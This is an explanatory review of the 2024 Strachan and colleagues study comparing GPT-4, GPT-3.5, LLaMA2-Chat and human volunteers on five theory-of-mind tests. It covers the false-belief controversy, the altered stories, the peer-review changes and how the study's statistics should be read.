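# GPT-4 and humans compared on a battery of theory-of-mind tests: the 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues

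## Theory of mind and how the study tested it

Theory of mind is the ability to track what others believe, know, want and intend, and to use that knowledge to explain or predict what they do. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in an article about chimpanzees. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, so one has to infer them and can then use the inferences to predict behaviour. Psychologists have since devised dozens of tests for it, including several for work with autistic children or people with schizophrenia.

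*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues), published in Nature Human Behaviour in May 2024, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA2-Chat and human volunteers on five theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 equalled or outscored people on false beliefs, irony, hints and a set of "strange stories". It did much worse than people at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts or offends the listener because the speaker does not know or has forgotten something. Strachan and colleagues argued that GPT-4 could work out the right answer to the faux pas stories but held back from committing to it. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores no longer describe what AI models can do, but the problem of how to interpret such scores is still relevant.

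### Why psychologists test false beliefs

The best-known test is a short story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The person taking the test then has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see the marble being moved to the box. Most children of two or three say she will look in the box. The test requires Sally's belief to be false. If she had watched the move, she would look in the box, and anyone could give that answer by reporting where the marble is, without considering what she believes. The answer would not show whether the respondent had used her belief or the marble's actual location.

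Wimmer and Perner built the first test of this kind in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used a simpler version with autistic children, which became the standard. Bloom and German (2000) explained that a child who passes has understood that Sally's mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes what she does. They pointed out that the child must also follow two characters through a narrative, grasp that Sally could not have seen the marble being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. A wrong answer may therefore come from a lapse of memory or attention, so testers usually also ask where the marble is and where it was at the start.

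A right answer can also mislead, because someone who always assumes that the character in the story is mistaken will pass every false belief item. Psychologists have mostly been able to set this worry aside with children, who encounter the story once, without preparation, but it became central to the debate about language models.

### The dispute of 2023

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. This second stage, called post-training, turns the model into a chat model, an assistant that people can talk to, and also affects how cautiously it answers. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-Chat are all chat models.

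*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of models on 40 false belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. In the March 2023 version of the paper, first posted on 4 February, a GPT-3.5 model solved 90% and the newly released GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind, until then thought uniquely human, might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

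Within weeks, Ullman (2023) replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which changed a detail in each of Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing that the bag held chocolate. Ullman argued that one such failure should outweigh a long run of successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on a pair of three-digit numbers, the sensible conclusion is that it never learned to multiply, not that it is 99% accurate.

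Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to GPT-4 in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. On Kosinski's standard stories about a moved object, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. When the containers were transparent, or when the object was on them rather than in them, it scored 0%. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.

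Kosinski revised his paper in response to some of the criticism. In the new version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task came with three control stories in which the character's belief is true, plus reversed copies of all four stories. A model had to get 16 answers right to pass one task. GPT-4's score fell to 75% and GPT-3.5's to 20%. Some of that drop reflects the much stricter pass mark, so the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

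The underlying worry was that the models had been trained on the tests. The classic tests have been in journals for decades, and a model trained on them and their answers may be able to pass without a theory of mind. Outsiders could not check because OpenAI does not publish what it trained the GPT models on, though Shapira and colleagues noted that the company had acknowledged training GPT-4 on test material from BIG-bench, a public collection of benchmarks. Kosinski had a research assistant write new stories for this reason, but new wording does little to solve the problem if a model has already learned the plot.

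Strachan and colleagues thought the debate needed a wider range of tests, many repetitions of each, and human scores on the same items. Human scores had been especially scarce. Ullman assumed that people would not be fooled by the altered stories, but when Strachan's group tested people on some of them, they also failed half of the alterations.

### The five tests and their new items

The battery, the set of tests that every model received, consisted of stories with questions to answer in free text.

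| Test | What the respondent has to do | Original items | Novel items |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where a character will look for an object | 4 | 3 |
| Irony | Judge whether a speaker believes their own remark | 12 | 0 |
| Faux pas | Recognise that a speaker gave offence without knowing it | 10 | 5 |
| Hinting | Say what an indirect remark means and what it asks for | 10 | 6 |
| Strange stories | Explain why a character says or does something not literally true | 8 | 4 |

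Each false belief and irony item had two versions, one with a false belief or an ironic remark and one without. Each session included one version of every story. The strange stories are the most demanding of the five tests, with plots about lying, misdirection and what one character knows about another's beliefs.

The researchers wrote the novel items to test for memorised answers, keeping the logic of the published stories but changing the content. A model that had only stored the published stories should do worse on the new ones, so a significant drop in its score would be strong evidence of memorisation. People also answered both kinds, so the researchers could tell whether the new stories were simply harder. The irony test did not need novel items because its original items, which came from an eye-tracking study, were not publicly available.

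Strachan and colleagues considered this control convincing for hinting and strange stories, where the respondent has to compose an explanation. They conceded that it is of limited strength for false belief and faux pas, where every item has the same structure and a respondent can succeed by learning that structure. A smaller problem, which they did not raise, is that the original items always came first in a session and the novel ones last, so a model that improved during a chat would have had an advantage on the novel items.

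The researchers checked the original items for such drift. According to the Supplementary Information to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the performance of GPT-4 and the main LLaMA2 model did not change with an item's position on any test. GPT-3.5's performance changed on three tests. When the researchers reran those three in random order, only the effect on irony remained, with more errors early in the session than late. The fixed order therefore probably did not distort GPT-4's results.

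### Sessions and models

Each model took each test 15 times, for a total of 75 sessions per model. Each session was a new chat containing all the items of one test. The model could refer back to its earlier answers within a chat but kept nothing between chats, so the researchers treated each session as an independent observation, like a single participant in the human data.

Treating each GPT-4 session as a participant is convenient but needs some care. Fifty people differ in experience, attention and temperament, whereas fifteen sessions with GPT-4 are repeated draws from one system and differ only because the model's output is partly random. The statistics can therefore show that this version of GPT-4 reliably scored above or below a sample of people on these stories, but they cannot support conclusions about language models as a class.

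Experimenters ran the GPT sessions by hand in ChatGPT's ordinary web interface. At the time, OpenAI limited users to 25 GPT-4 messages every three hours, so one experimenter ran all the GPT-4 sessions while four others shared the GPT-3.5 sessions. The team collected the GPT data for the battery in April 2023, about a month after GPT-4's release. The paper lists no sampling settings for either GPT model.

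The team tested LLaMA2-Chat in October and November 2023, using a script to deliver the items. Every session opened with the instruction "You are a helpful AI assistant". The team set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0.7. A "top P" of 0.9 limited that choice to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. A repetition penalty of 1.1 discouraged the model from repeating itself, and the team limited answers to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team used the software Langchain to give the model a memory of earlier items, which ChatGPT sessions have built in.

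LLaMA2-Chat comes in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. (The article's methods section has "tokens" here, evidently a mistake, since the supplement gives the same figures as parameters.) All three models sometimes produced unscorable answers, such as a repetition of the question, and the researchers generated those again. This was rare with the largest model but happened often enough with the two smaller ones that the researchers doubted the quality of their data and moved their results to the supplement.

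Those results mostly run in the expected direction, with the largest model scoring highest. On false belief, the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 29 percentage points above each of the others. The test statistic was 225, the maximum for comparing 15 sessions with 15, which means that every one of its sessions outscored every one of theirs. It led the middle and smallest models by 30 and 53 points on hinting, and by 25 and 31 on strange stories. On faux pas it led the middle model by only 5 points and the smallest by 25. The exception was irony, where it was not reliably better than either smaller model. From here on, LLaMA2 means the 70-billion version unless otherwise specified.

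### The human participants

The total of 1,907 people covers three separate experiments, and most of these people never took a full test.

| Experiment | People | Sessions per model | When the models took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery of five tests | 250 | 75 | GPT: April 2023; LLaMA2: October to November 2023 |
| Faux pas likelihood test | none | 15 | GPT: April to May 2023; LLaMA2: October to November 2023 |
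| Belief likelihood test | 900 | 270 | October to November 2023 |
| False belief perturbations | 757 | 225 | October to November 2023 |

The three experiments listed below the battery are follow-ups. The faux pas likelihood test repeats the faux pas stories, but the question is whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. The belief likelihood test varies the speaker's remark so that it implies ignorance, knowledge, or neither. The perturbations are false belief stories changed, as in Ullman's work, so that the familiar answer should no longer be correct.

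Each person in the battery took one test, with about 50 people per test, so each comparison between GPT-4 and people on a test rests on about 50 human scores and 15 GPT-4 sessions. The paper lists the false belief group as 51 people in one place and 49 in another; with 51, the five groups add up to 250. In the belief likelihood test and the perturbations, each person read one story and answered the questions about it. The belief likelihood test had 18 items (six stories with three remarks each), which comes to 900 people at 50 per item. The perturbations had 15 items (three false belief stories in five versions each), for which the team recruited 757 people.

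The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and offered £12 an hour. Participants were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. The team collected no other demographic details. It excluded 13 people who appeared to have used a language model to write their answers or whose responses did not address the questions. Participants in the battery took part in June and July 2023, and the others took part that November.

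People and models read the same written stories. The human participants, recruited on Prolific, typed their answers into a text box that required at least two characters, so they could answer with just "no". Chat models tend to write a paragraph, and this difference matters most on tests that give higher scores for a full explanation.

### What changed during peer review

The dates in the table fall into two groups because the researchers expanded the study during peer review. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies, shows that the first manuscript was titled "Testing Theory of Mind in GPT Models and Humans". It included the battery and the faux pas likelihood test, and the only models tested were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 6 October 2023 the editors declined to accept it in that form and asked for substantial revision.

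One referee objected that nobody could replicate results from ChatGPT, a closed system that OpenAI kept changing, and proposed adding a model whose weights anyone can download. Strachan and colleagues therefore added LLaMA2. Another referee, an expert in theory of mind, asked for stories that departed from the standard plot and noted that a model with a fixed bias can do well on a test whose correct answer never changes. The researchers added the perturbations in response to the first point and the belief likelihood test in response to the second. They wrote that LLaMA2's results were another reason for the belief likelihood test. LLaMA2 had done worst on the other tests but had beaten people on faux pas, and they suspected this was due to a did-not-know bias, a tendency to say that a character did not know, whatever the story implies.

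In the same exchange, a referee asked why the researchers had not given each item its own chat. They replied that the published tests are validated as wholes and that they wanted to keep them intact. For the two new experiments, which had no such tradition, they followed the suggestion and put each story in a separate chat.

The theory-of-mind referee praised the extra work but still opposed publication, mainly because the models failed on the altered stories and the referee thought the paper gave this too little attention. The journal accepted the article anyway and published the referees' reports with it.

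In the spring of 2023, the team attributed GPT-4's faux pas score to excessive caution. They ran the experiment that checks this explanation against a simple bias about six months later, and OpenAI could have altered the model behind the name GPT-4 in the meantime. The team describes the GPT models as evolving systems, and the article doesn't establish that the GPT-4 tested in October was the same model as the one tested in April.

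### Scoring and statistics

Five members of the team scored the answers by hand. Each scored all the sessions of one test and a fifth of the sessions of another, so two people scored part of every test. The two scorers agreed on more than 95% of the answers they shared. Agreement was lowest, though still above 88%, on the human and GPT-3.5 answers to the strange stories. The group settled the remaining cases together.

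Most items earned 1 point or 0. A strange story earned up to 2 points: 2 for an explanation in terms of what the characters think, and 1 for an adequate explanation that doesn't mention their thoughts. On the faux pas test, the researchers counted only the last of the four questions, which asks whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. They converted each session's points into a proportion of the maximum and compared these scores.

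For each comparison, they used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. This suits the data because many scores were at or near the maximum, which would make an average misleading. They compared three models with people on four tests, making twelve comparisons. They left out false belief because nearly all people and models answered correctly. Across twelve comparisons, a small P value may appear by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest P value by twelve, the next smallest by eleven, and so on.

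A P value indicates whether a difference is likely to be real but is a poor measure of its size. The paper reports size as r = z/√N, where z is the standardised result of the Wilcoxon test and N is the total number of people and sessions. An r near 0 means that the two groups' scores overlap almost completely, and values above 0.5 conventionally count as large.

Where a test found no significant difference, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which here is how well the hypothesis of a difference predicts the data divided by how well the hypothesis of no difference does. For GPT-3.5 and people on the hinting test, the Bayes factor was 0.33, so their scores were three times as likely if the two did not differ. A value close to 1 does not clearly favor either hypothesis. GPT-4's scores on original and novel hinting stories did not differ significantly, but the Bayes factor was 0.91, so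 15 sessions were too few to conclude that it did equally well on both.

One column of numbers in the paper needs a warning. The results section gives a "Z" for every comparison, and for GPT-4 on the faux pas test it reads Z = −0.40, P = 5.42 × 10⁻⁵, r = 0.55. These cannot all be right if Z is the z of the formula. A z of −0.40 is an unremarkable result, with a P value of about 0.69. Working backwards from r, with 51 people and 15 sessions, gives

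z = r × √N = 0.55 × √66 ≈ 4.5

leaving the sign aside. A z of 4.5 has an uncorrected P value of about 0.000007, and after the Holm correction that comes out close to the value in the paper.

The printed Z is most likely a difference in score. This is an inference, as the article does not define the number. In the Supplementary Information, tables for the same kind of test list an "Estimate", with values such as 0.27, separately from a "Statistic", with values such as 595. In the comparisons between models and people, the printed Z values also move in steps that match the number of points available on the original items. Faux pas and hinting have ten original stories each, and their values are all multiples of a tenth. Irony has twelve, and its values are 0, −0.17 and −0.42, which match zero, minus two twelfths and minus five twelfths. The strange stories offer sixteen points, and their values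 correspond to one or two sixteenths.

On this reading, GPT-4's −0.40 means that a typical session got about four fewer of the ten faux pas stories right than a typical person did. The reading also explains how GPT-4 could have a Z of 0.00 on irony with a P value of 0.040, which otherwise looks impossible. So many people had a perfect irony score that the typical gap between a person and a session was zero, although people's scores overall ranked below GPT-4's.

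## The false belief task and its altered versions

### The standard story and its control

The false belief items in the battery keep the plot of the Sally and Anne story and change the details. In one such story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in the cupboard and goes to school. While she is away, Mia moves the juice to the fridge and then goes to work. Lucy comes home, and the respondent has to say where she will look for the juice. The right answer is the cupboard, because she left it there, as with Sally's marble.

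People who read the story know that the juice is in the fridge, and they have to set that knowledge aside to answer from Lucy's point of view. Strachan and colleagues consider this the hard part for people, and suggest that GPT may not have this difficulty because it has no viewpoint of its own.

In the true-belief version of each story, which served as a control, the second character moves a different object. Mia might put a loaf of bread in the fridge and leave the juice where it was. Lucy's belief about the juice is then correct, and she will again look in the cupboard.

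The control helps explain wrong answers. Someone who answers "the fridge" to the false belief story may have ignored what Lucy believes or just repeated the last place in the story. The fridge is also the last place in the control, but the juice has never been there, so anyone who repeats the last place will get the control wrong too. Someone who gets only the false belief story wrong is having trouble with the belief itself. The models got both right, so they could not have been naming the last place.

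This control does not rule out another shortcut. In both versions the right answer is the place where the returning character left the object, so a respondent who always named that place would get a perfect score without considering what anyone had seen. In the review file that Nature Human Behaviour published, the researchers mention a similar risk, that a model might succeed by naming the first location in the story. To detect this kind of habit, a control has to let the character watch the move, which makes the new location the right answer.

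Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used controls of that kind with 17 models whose weights anyone can download. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. Asking where a character "thinks" the object is, rather than where the character goes to get it, also raised scores on false beliefs and lowered them on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often write "thinks" when they know the thinker is wrong, and that models learn to expect the belief to be false. GPT-4's correct answers to the true-belief stories are evidence that it doesn't simply treat every character as mistaken, but they do not rule out that it just names the place where the character left the object.

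On the original items, all three models and the human participants got nearly everything right. Scores on the novel items were almost as high. Five of 51 people made one error each, typically by failing to name a container ("He'll look in the room"). Because the scores were so uniform, Strachan and colleagues ran no significance test. GPT-4 matched people here, but both reached the top of the scale, and a harder test might have separated them. The team also included two "catch" stories with small changes to the plot, but did not report the results because they went beyond the goals of the study.

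### Changing the plot

The theory-of-mind referee who had asked for stories with a different plot gave an example. Anna puts two friends' concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth while she goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out to check the seats, but she moves them to the front pocket only after Anna comes back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would later check the side pocket because she had put the tickets there.

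This story includes the control that the battery lacked. Beth moves the tickets in Anna's presence, so Anna should look in the new place, and a model that names where the character left the object will get it wrong. The story is slightly unfair, though, because it never states that Anna is watching. The referee guessed that psychologists who had read too many Sally and Anne stories would get it wrong if they skimmed it. One answer to one story is also weak evidence.

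The researchers responded with a larger experiment based on four changes that Ullman had made to a story about John, Mark and a cat. They applied each change to that story, to the one about Lucy's orange juice, and to a third, in which a grandmother moves the biscuits that her granddaughter Grace likes. Each model gave 45 answers per version, 15 for each story, and 150 to 152 people answered each version.

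The orange juice story illustrates the changes to the task. The labels "passed" and "failed" in the table follow the descriptions in the supplement. Strachan and colleagues plot average scores there, but they set no pass mark and report no significance tests for this experiment.

| Version | What is different | Right answer | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Cupboard | Passed | Passed | Passed |
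| Transparent containers | Mia moves the juice from a clear plastic box to a glass-fronted cabinet | Cabinet | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| "On" instead of "in" | Mia moves the juice from on top of the cupboard to on top of the fridge, and Lucy looks around when she returns | On the fridge | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Told character | Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her | Fridge | Passed | Failed | Failed |
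| Mover | The question is where Mia will look | Fridge | Passed | Not among the listed failures | Passed |

The GPT models' result on the mover version is less clear than the others. Strachan and colleagues do not list it among the failures, but they describe only LLaMA2 as passing this version consistently.

LLaMA2's results on all five versions match a single rule: people look for an object where they last handled it. Lucy last handled the juice at the cupboard, so the rule gives the right answer to the standard story. It wrongly gives the old location when the containers are transparent, when the juice is in plain view on top of the furniture, and when Mia has texted Lucy. Mia last handled the juice at the fridge, so the rule also gets the mover version right. Because the rule uses no information about what a character has seen or heard, LLaMA2's correct answers are weak evidence that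 it tracks beliefs, though the match does not prove that it follows the rule.

Ullman's original results for GPT-3.5 look similar, with one exception. Ullman measured the probability the model gave each container when completing a sentence about what the character thinks and another about where the character will look. These are the probabilities for the wrong container, where the cat had been before the move.

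| Change to the cat story | "Thinks" | "Will look" |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | 94% | 90% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 97% | 74% |
| Told character | 97% | 94% |
| Mover | 99% | 54% |

In one of Ullman's versions, Mark puts the cat in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave a very high probability to the completion that he thinks it is in the basket. Ullman included this version because it adds nothing complicated to the story, and suspected that a model trained on many Sally and Anne stories might have learned that people look for things where they are not. When the sentence was about where Mark will look, the model gave the box and the basket similar probabilities. This fits the later finding by Kouwenhoven and colleagues that the word "thinks" makes models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character. Strachan's team asked only where the character will look, which may have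 made their mover version easier than Ullman's "thinks" question.

Using three stories and repeated answers was an improvement, because single results can be very fragile. In an early version of his paper, Ullman accidentally typed two spaces instead of one before a sentence in the story about the transparent bag of popcorn. GPT-3.5's preferred completion for what Sam loves eating was chocolate with the extra space and popcorn without it.

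Ullman also worried that companies would train later models on his published examples, which would make the examples useless as tests. The cat stories in the follow-up match his almost word for word, and the GPT models still failed three of the four altered versions about eight months after he posted his stories. If OpenAI had trained the models on these stories by then, the training had not helped much.

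### Why people failed too

Two of Ullman's changes made a large difference to how the people tested by Strachan and colleagues answered, although Ullman had said his changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM" (theory of mind). Like the models, people tended to answer that the character would look for the object where the character had left it, even when it was in plain view somewhere else.

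The wording of the stories makes this less surprising. In the transparent version, Lucy enters the kitchen but is never described as looking at the containers. The question is where she will look when she comes home. A reader could reasonably imagine her walking straight to the plastic box and noticing the juice in the cabinet a moment later. On that reading, the old location is a sensible answer, and a person who gives it has understood what Lucy believes as she walks in.

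Strachan and colleagues also point to timing. In the two versions that people failed, Lucy can correct her belief only after she returns. In the two that they passed, the character has the right belief before coming back, either from a text message or from having moved the juice. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the "on" version states that Lucy looks around the kitchen, and people failed that one too.

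The researchers also argued that the altered versions test more than theory of mind, since a respondent has to know that people can see through glass, or that a carton on top of a fridge is visible. A model might fail because it follows the familiar plot, or because it does not account for such physical facts.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), tested this explanation on a different false belief task, which involves a mislabelled container. In their stories, a transparent container holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two foods she loves eating. GPT-4 chose correctly about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then added one small piece of information at a time to find out which missing step was causing the errors.

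| Change to the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Stating explicitly that the container was see-through made no difference, so GPT-4 probably did not fail because it misunderstood transparency. It did well only when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that the model did not infer that someone who looks at something recognises it. This weakens the idea that the altered stories mainly test physics, because working out what someone knows from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. Ullman cites evidence that young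 children can already do it. However, the sentence about Anna recognising the contents nearly gives away the answer, and the experiment did not include people, so it cannot explain why people failed Strachan's version.

### The dispute over the human results

The human results did not persuade the theory-of-mind referee, who wrote that the models seemed to do much worse than people. The referee argued that pointing out that people also get some multiplications wrong is a poor defence of a machine that is said to multiply. The referee thought the important question was whether people and models made their errors in the same way and for the same reasons.

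The referee also rejected the argument about physical knowledge, because the standard story requires such knowledge too. A person who reasons through that story does need to know that Sally cannot see the marble move while she is in another room, and that she cannot see it inside a box when she returns. But a model that has learned the standard plot can give the right answer without knowing either, so its success on the standard version does not show that it would know Sally could see into a glass cabinet. This defence requires accepting that the standard score may reflect familiarity with the plot.

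In their final reply, included in the Nature Human Behaviour file, the researchers agreed that perfect scores on the classic task raise a concern about overtraining. They maintained that failures on the altered versions were hard to interpret, because people also failed half of these versions and because the changes involved the physical surroundings. As for why models and people make errors, they pointed to their follow-up experiments on faux pas, but those experiments used a different test and cannot explain the mistakes on the false belief task.

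Ullman later accepted part of the criticism. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) acknowledge the new human data and now recommend measuring human performance wherever possible and adding controls for everything else that an altered story demands. They write that if a model fails because it cannot connect transparency with what a character sees, one should hesitate to attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind. They add in a footnote that the models still did significantly worse than people, so one could stress either that both are imperfect or that people are better.

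### When the character hears about the move

The text-message version matters most in this dispute because neither of the researchers' reasons for caution applies to it. People passed it, so it was not too confusing for someone with a theory of mind. It uses the ordinary cupboard and fridge, so it requires no more knowledge of glass or lines of sight than the standard story does. The only new fact is that Mia told Lucy about the move and Lucy believed her. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2 still failed it.

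The text message version also shows that people were not just following the rule about where a character last handled the object. That rule could explain why people and models gave the same wrong answer on the transparent and "on" versions, but with the text message, people changed their answer to the fridge. They were not just reporting where the juice really was, because people recruited in the same way who read the standard story did not do so. They must have taken Lucy's new information into account.

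Ullman's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. The transparent and "on" versions cannot show that a model lacks theory of mind, since people fail them too. The told-character version still shows that the 2023 models could answer the standard question perfectly yet miss a plain change in what a character believed. Strachan and colleagues report in the article that the GPT models did poorly on the altered stories and that people failed half of them. The finding that people passed a version that GPT-4 failed appears only in the supplement.

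The told-character story has its own flaw. After Mia's text message, it continues with a sentence from the standard version: "She doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away." The same sentence, with the names and rooms changed, appears in all 15 stories. It fits poorly with the text message, because Lucy knows what Mia planned to do and believes her. A very literal reader could reason that Lucy knows only the plan, not whether Mia carried it out, and answer "the cupboard".

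The mover version is odder still, because it states that neither Lucy nor Mia knows what happened while they were away, although Mia moved the juice herself before she left. Strictly, the sentence covers only the time when both were out, but it could easily suggest that Mia has forgotten or that someone else has moved the juice since. Ullman's stories contained the same sentence, and the researchers kept it when they adapted the stories. The mover version also has Mia leave for work and come back from school.

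Hu and colleagues describe why a leftover sentence like this can mislead. When children watch a scene with dolls, nobody announces what a character doesn't know. In a written story, readers assume that the writer included each detail for a reason, so a statement about Lucy's ignorance looks like a hint that she will make a mistake. A model that gives this hint more weight than the text message will choose the cupboard. The model would still differ from people, who read the same sentence and were not misled, but the reason could be how it handles conflicting statements and not a general inability to update a character's belief.

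Another of Ullman's stories suggests that the sentence about Lucy's ignorance does not fully explain the errors, at least for GPT-3.5. A friend tells Sam that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes her friend. Nothing in the story states that Sam is unaware of what happened, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability to her believing that the bag was full of chocolate. But this story also contains a distraction, because it ends with Sam reading "chocolate" on the label. The direct test would be to delete only the sentence about Lucy's ignorance and ask GPT-4 again, but none of the 15 stories does this.

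## Irony, hinting and strange stories: where GPT-4 scored above people

GPT-4 scored higher than people on all three of the irony, hinting and strange stories tests, which left slightly more room for differences than the standard false belief stories. The table gives Strachan and colleagues' comparison of each model with people on the original items. The first number in each cell is the article's "Z", read here as a difference in score, so 0.10 means a tenth of the maximum.

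| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Above people: 0.00, r = 0.32, P = 0.040 | Below: −0.17, r = 0.64, P < 0.001 | Below: −0.42, r = 0.70, P < 0.001 |
| Hinting | Above people: 0.00, r = 0.32, P = 0.040 | No significant difference: 0.00, r = 0.06, P = 0.63 | Below: −0.20, r = 0.57, P < 0.001 |
| Strange stories | Above people: 0.13, r = 0.60, P < 0.001 | No significant difference: −0.06, r = 0.24, P = 0.11 | Below: −0.13, r = 0.41, P = 0.005 |

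### Irony

An ironic speaker typically means the opposite of what they say and is mocking someone or something. To recognize irony, a reader has to infer from what has just happened that the speaker doesn't believe the remark. Each story in the irony test ended with a remark, and respondents had to say whether the speaker believed it.

In an invented example of the format, Tom's friend promises to help him move house but arrives after the last box is in the van. Tom says ironically, "You're always so reliable." In the non-ironic version, the friend arrives at dawn and carries most of the boxes, and Tom says the same words sincerely.

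The real items came from *Processing of Written Irony in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Au-Yeung, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2015), which tracked the eye movements of autistic and non-autistic adults as they read. Strachan's team took twelve stories that had served as comprehension checks and shortened them to end with the remark. Both groups had understood the statements equally well. Comprehension checks are usually easy for adults, so high scores were to be expected.

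These items were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The models could still have learned the general pattern, since cheerful remarks about bad events are common in ordinary writing. In the review file that Nature Human Behaviour published, the researchers also acknowledged that this was the only one of the five tests psychologists had not validated.

The GPT models occasionally contradicted themselves, opening with "yes" and then explaining that the speaker did not believe the remark. The researchers based their scores for these answers on the explanation.

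Of the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 got every non-ironic remark right and made all its errors on the ironic ones, as one would expect from a model that tends to take remarks literally. LLaMA2 made mistakes on both kinds. It typically got about five fewer stories right than people did. Most people scored at or near twelve out of twelve, so LLaMA2 scored roughly seven, compared with the six expected from guessing.

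GPT-4 did well on both ironic and non-ironic remarks, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. This makes the irony test better controlled than the false belief test, in which a model could get both versions right by always naming the place where the character left the object.

### GPT-3.5 improved during the irony test

GPT-3.5 also got better at irony as the session went on. In the supplement, Strachan and colleagues used logistic regression and estimated that its odds of a correct answer rose by about 20% with each irony story. GPT-3.5 seemed to improve during the strange stories too, but to get worse during the faux pas test.

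GPT-3.5 had also seemed to improve during the strange stories and to get worse during the faux pas test. Shuffling the stories shrank the slopes of these trends to 0.01 and −0.01, so they probably came from where particular stories were placed.

GPT-3.5's input included its earlier answers, so a run of ironic stories may have made it more likely to interpret the next remark as ironic. It could also have improved on the shuffled irony test without getting better at recognising irony, because every item was ironic and it could just repeat an earlier answer. Repetition is a poor explanation for the smaller trend in the main data, where ironic and sincere remarks were mixed. But those items were in a fixed order, so the trend may reflect differences in their difficulty.

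GPT-4 showed no such trend, but this is weak evidence that order did not matter, because it made so few mistakes that a trend would have been hard to detect.

### What "above people" means near the top of the scale

An invented set of irony scores shows how GPT-4 could rank significantly above people with an estimated difference of 0.00. If all 15 GPT-4 sessions and 33 of the 50 people had perfect scores, and the other 17 people each missed one story, the typical difference between a session and a person would be zero, because two-thirds of the people would have matched GPT-4. But 17 people would have scored below GPT-4 and none above it, so the Wilcoxon test would give an r of about 0.32, the published value.

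The real scores may not have matched this example exactly, but the result must mean something similar, which is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than people did on questions that most people could answer. Psychologists call it a ceiling effect when a test is too easy to separate the best respondents from the merely good ones. Such a test cannot show that GPT-4 understands irony or hints better than an attentive adult, because an attentive adult would also get everything right.

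The statistical evidence for this small advantage is moderate. Working backwards from r gives a P value of about 0.01 on each test before the Holm correction. The corrected values are identical because the correction never gives a weaker result a smaller P value than a stronger one.

In the supplementary data, people's mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the stories within each test. That pattern fits occasional lapses of attention or hurried answers better than stories that were too subtle for people. GPT-3.5's errors were more uneven than people's on irony and strange stories, and LLaMA2's were more uneven on all three tests. The researchers found no sign that people and models tended to fail on the same stories.

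### Hinting

The hinting task tests whether someone recognises an indirect request. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such tests, quotes an item in which Rebecca's birthday is approaching and she tells her father that she loves animals, especially dogs. The respondent has to say what Rebecca really means and what she wants her father to do. A good answer is that she wants him to get her a dog for her birthday. Someone who answers only that Rebecca likes dogs has missed the request.

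Psychologists normally give this test in person. *Measuring mentalizing*, a comparison of ways to score the test, describes how the tester reads each story aloud and awards 2 points if the person understands the hint. If not, the tester gives a second hint, and the person can still earn 1 point.

Strachan and colleagues dropped the follow-up. Each respondent had one attempt, scored 1 or 0, and to earn the point had to identify both what the remark meant and what action it was meant to prompt. The researchers describe this scoring as more conservative than that of earlier studies, and it does make the test harder.

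It may also have made the test harder for people than for GPT-4. A chat model usually writes a full paragraph, which is likely to cover both parts of the answer. A person filling in an online survey might type only "she wants a dog", even if they know that her father is supposed to buy it, and a strict scorer could mark that as incomplete. A tester in the room could have asked for the rest. Some of GPT-4's small advantage may therefore come from fuller answers rather than a better grasp of hints.

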